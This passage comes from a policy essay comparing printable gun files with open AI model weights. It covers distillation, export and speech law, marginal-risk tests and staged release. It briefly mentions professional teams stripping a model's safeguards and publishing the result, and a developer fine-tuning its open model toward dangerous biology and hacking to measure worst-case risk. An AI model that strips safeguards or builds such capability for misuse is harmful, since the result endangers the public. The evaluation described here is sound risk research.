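Deterrence can also wear off. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, divide potential misusers of a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with one powerful computer, professional teams, and actors with resources comparable to a model developer's. They note that an ordinary user doesn't have to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it and publish the result. Likewise, one of the 100 determined users in the example could set up a convenient new site, and many of the 810 might return. Ordinary users would find it harder to use the largest models this way, because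 running them takes a lot of computing power.

The value of a delay depends on what people can do with the time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compared holding back a dangerous model to keeping a software flaw secret until the company responsible has had time to patch it. Alexander estimates that closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and thinks that closed models, if they were reliably safe, could help people prepare in that time. Delaying a gun design by six months would help much less, because police and potential victims have no equivalent of a patch to install. So even if suppression only causes delay, it could be nearly useless against printed guns and still worthwhile against an AI model that is good at hacking.

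### How alike are guns and weights?

| Point of comparison | Printable guns | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the original | A cheap printer, some materials and a lot of unpaid time | About $6 million in computing for Llama 2 at early-2024 prices; probably far more for the largest models now |
| Cost of changes | Little for a cosmetic remix; years of work for a new gun | Hours on one or two specialized processors for a small model; a rented cluster for the largest |
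| Physical inputs | A printer, plastic, hardware and ammunition | Processors and electricity, which users can often rent |
| Testing | Someone has to fire the gun, at some risk of injury and, in many countries, prison | Software can run the tests, though they may miss dangerous abilities |
| Concentration of hubs | A few main hubs, but the files are small and easy to keep elsewhere | Most modified language models are on Hugging Face, and the largest models are costly to host |
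| Can volunteers make a successor from nothing? | Yes, on a home computer | Not one that competes with leading models |

Some of these differences make weights harder to control than guns. *Artificial Influence* (2023) observes that a thief who steals a model can copy it across the internet, while nobody can copy centrifuges or uranium ore. A printed gun is somewhere in between, because anyone can copy the file but each gun takes materials and days of work. A modified model is ready to use once it is downloaded to a suitable computer. Models are also easier to test, since a hobbyist can compare ten versions overnight without risking injury.

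File-sharing hubs matter in both cases, but probably more for models. According to Tom's Hardware's *We spoke with Thingiverse about its new AI-driven ghost gun detection*, Thingiverse added restrictions on gun designs after pressure from Manhattan's district attorney, but gun designers already had their own hubs. An equally strict policy at Hugging Face would affect the site where most people look for modified language models.

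The largest difference between printed guns and open model weights is who can make a successor. Kapoor and colleagues calculated that training Llama 2 cost about $6 million, based on Meta's 3.3 million hours of processor time at a rental price of $1.80 an hour. *Artificial Influence* noted in 2023 that such costs kept training out of reach of hobbyists but not of many companies, universities and governments.

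If every hub for gun files closed, a designer could start again with free software and a household printer. People who fine-tune models depend on companies to publish base models. If companies stopped, hobbyists could go on modifying the old models, but they would fall further behind each time a company trained a better one.

Base models also need someone to pay for them. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in developing the most advanced models. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this question, and Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) questions his claim. If Ball is right, publishing weights could reduce the supply of better models to modify later. This concern hardly applies to gun design, where volunteers do most of the work without investors.

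### Can distillation replace a base model?

Distillation reduces this dependence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it as training in which a "student" model learns by imitating the outputs of a more powerful "teacher". In the simplest version, a developer sends the teacher thousands of questions, saves the answers and fine-tunes the student on them. The student can gain some of the teacher's skill without anyone repeating the research behind it.

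The Stanford chatbot Alpaca was an early example. Its makers fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, so they still needed a model that Meta had paid to train.

Distillation therefore helps a group that already has a capable student model and access to a better teacher. It doesn't let hobbyists start from nothing, and the teacher's owner can try to block people who appear to be copying it. Truth on the Market describes the US government turning to trade and sanctions tools over conduct that the government says involved fraudulent access to models and smuggled chips. Tech Policy Press reports that some US officials also suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. These disputes are about companies that have their own models and computing power.

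Hobbyists can still benefit from closed models indirectly, because a company can distil one into its own model and publish the weights for anyone to fine-tune. Restricting a single publisher is therefore less likely to keep an ability from the public for long. But volunteers have much less independence than gun designers, because they still rely on an expensive original model and a company willing to publish the distilled one.

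### Different treatment in law

US export rules have treated gun files and model weights in opposite ways. Published information is generally exempt from these rules. Everytown explains that the Commerce Department made an exception for gun files that are ready to go into a printer or other machine, which remain controlled even when they are posted online. Everytown considers this exception too narrow. When the Biden administration introduced controls on some advanced closed weights in January 2025, it excluded models whose weights were public, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*.

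Free-speech law might also treat gun files and model weights differently. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, while even an expert can't read a list of billions of weights. He thinks weights mainly tell a machine what to do, and so deserve much less protection. He mentions printed guns only in passing, when citing a judge's dissent in a case about gun files. His reasoning seems to leave a CAD file better protected than weights, because another designer can open the file and see how the part works.

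Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building speech protections into any licensing system. If Rozenshtein is right, a government could find it easier to restrict weights than gun files, which is another reason to doubt that efforts to suppress weights would turn out the same way as efforts to suppress gun files.

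### One publisher among many

Step 5 could be true even if the comparison with guns fails. Restricting one company achieves little if its competitors publish something similar, regardless of what volunteers do. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that since 2023 the numbers of open models and of organizations making them have grown faster than those for closed models. The performance gap between open and closed models has also shrunk.

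But there are still far fewer of these organizations than people with 3D printers. They need large amounts of computing, and many are well-known companies that a government can easily find. A rule that covered most of them might achieve what a rule against one could not, but they are in several countries, which makes such a rule difficult. Just Security calls export controls on open models an imperfect solution that does little about domestic misuse, and favors deciding model by model.

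That approach requires a way to judge how much difference one release makes. Researchers call this marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-part test for it in 2024:

1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out.
2. Establish how serious it already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
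4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They applied the test to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this made the six studies insufficient to show an added risk, but didn't make them wrong.

In their two examples, they judged the added risk low for finding software flaws automatically and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Attackers already had tools for finding flaws, there was no known case of criminals successfully using open models for it, and defenders could use the same models. Fine-tuned image models, however, let people without any skill make sexual images of a particular person, and many image models could run on a phone. It was too late to contain those models, but they thought a crackdown on versions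 made to produce such images was feasible. Civitai took a step in that direction in 2025 by banning models of real people.

The finding about software flaws is now out of date. It relied on the assumption that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change dramatically as models improved. By 2026 Alexander was describing AI as very good, "maybe superhuman", at hacking, which is consistent with Moonshot's test results. The six questions are still useful, but their answers become outdated quickly.

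OpenAI made a similar comparison before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The modified models did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the company's "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss "may marginally increase biological capabilities". These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish, though the company was judging its own product.

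*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that, in the same period, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. On that measure, holding back gpt-oss would have kept little from the public. This is good evidence for step 5, though it doesn't involve volunteers improving a file.

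The weakness of the marginal-risk test is that the baseline moves with each release. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond the last one, while the total risk keeps growing. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend as well as each release. They also want the most intensive testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and lighter measures for models well behind.

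The same test helps explain why people disagree about printed guns. According to the Fortune commentary, an American who wanted a gun would find it much easier to buy one, so a file added little. In a European country where barrels need a licence, a design without regulated parts adds more. Tse and colleagues likewise say that a model could be an acceptable risk in a society with strong defences and an unacceptable one elsewhere. Publishers of weights can't easily use that distinction, because people in both places can download the same file.

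### The decision before release

Some people accept step 1 but draw the opposite lesson, that because nobody can undo a release, the most important decision is whether to make it. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that developers should weigh risks and benefits and test a model thoroughly before they publish its weights, rather than commit to openness in advance. It says that releasing a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction would be irresponsible.

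Developers can follow this lesson and still publish weights eventually. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers first offer limited access and publish the weights only if no serious harm has appeared after a sufficient time. The Chinese company Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. It first had selected security partners test the model, then broadened access, and published the full weights after finishing its safety evaluations.

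Printed guns are a poor model for this kind of caution. Wilson could publish the Liberator without asking anyone, and the State Department's letter arrived three days later. If he had changed his mind, another hobbyist could have designed a plastic pistol. But only a company or similarly well-funded organization can afford to train a leading base model, and it normally has staff who can test the model before release. The think tank CFG complains that the decision to release still depends entirely on the developer's judgement, without shared standards. Tech Policy Press opposes a ban on open models but would require their developers to reduce foreseeable risks.

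There are good objections to relying on the decision before release. Testers can't predict everything that strangers will do to a model over several years. Deliberately fine-tuning it for harm, as OpenAI did, partly addresses this, but the result depends on how hard the testers try and which tools exist at the time. A less cautious competitor may also publish an equivalent model while a cautious company waits. Delay also keeps the model from security teams and researchers. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't weigh the benefits of a release.

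Alexander would put off the question of a ban until there has been some harm. He expects the first serious incident to be limited and governments to react strongly to it, so he sees little point in pushing for a ban now. A ban after the incident could cover new models and the main hubs, but by step 1 the model responsible would stay in circulation. That matters less if the early attacks are small and defenders have better models by then. Alexander admits that this might not hold for bioterrorism. Attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so quickly, that a model might be able to help with a very large attack before a small one has given any warning.
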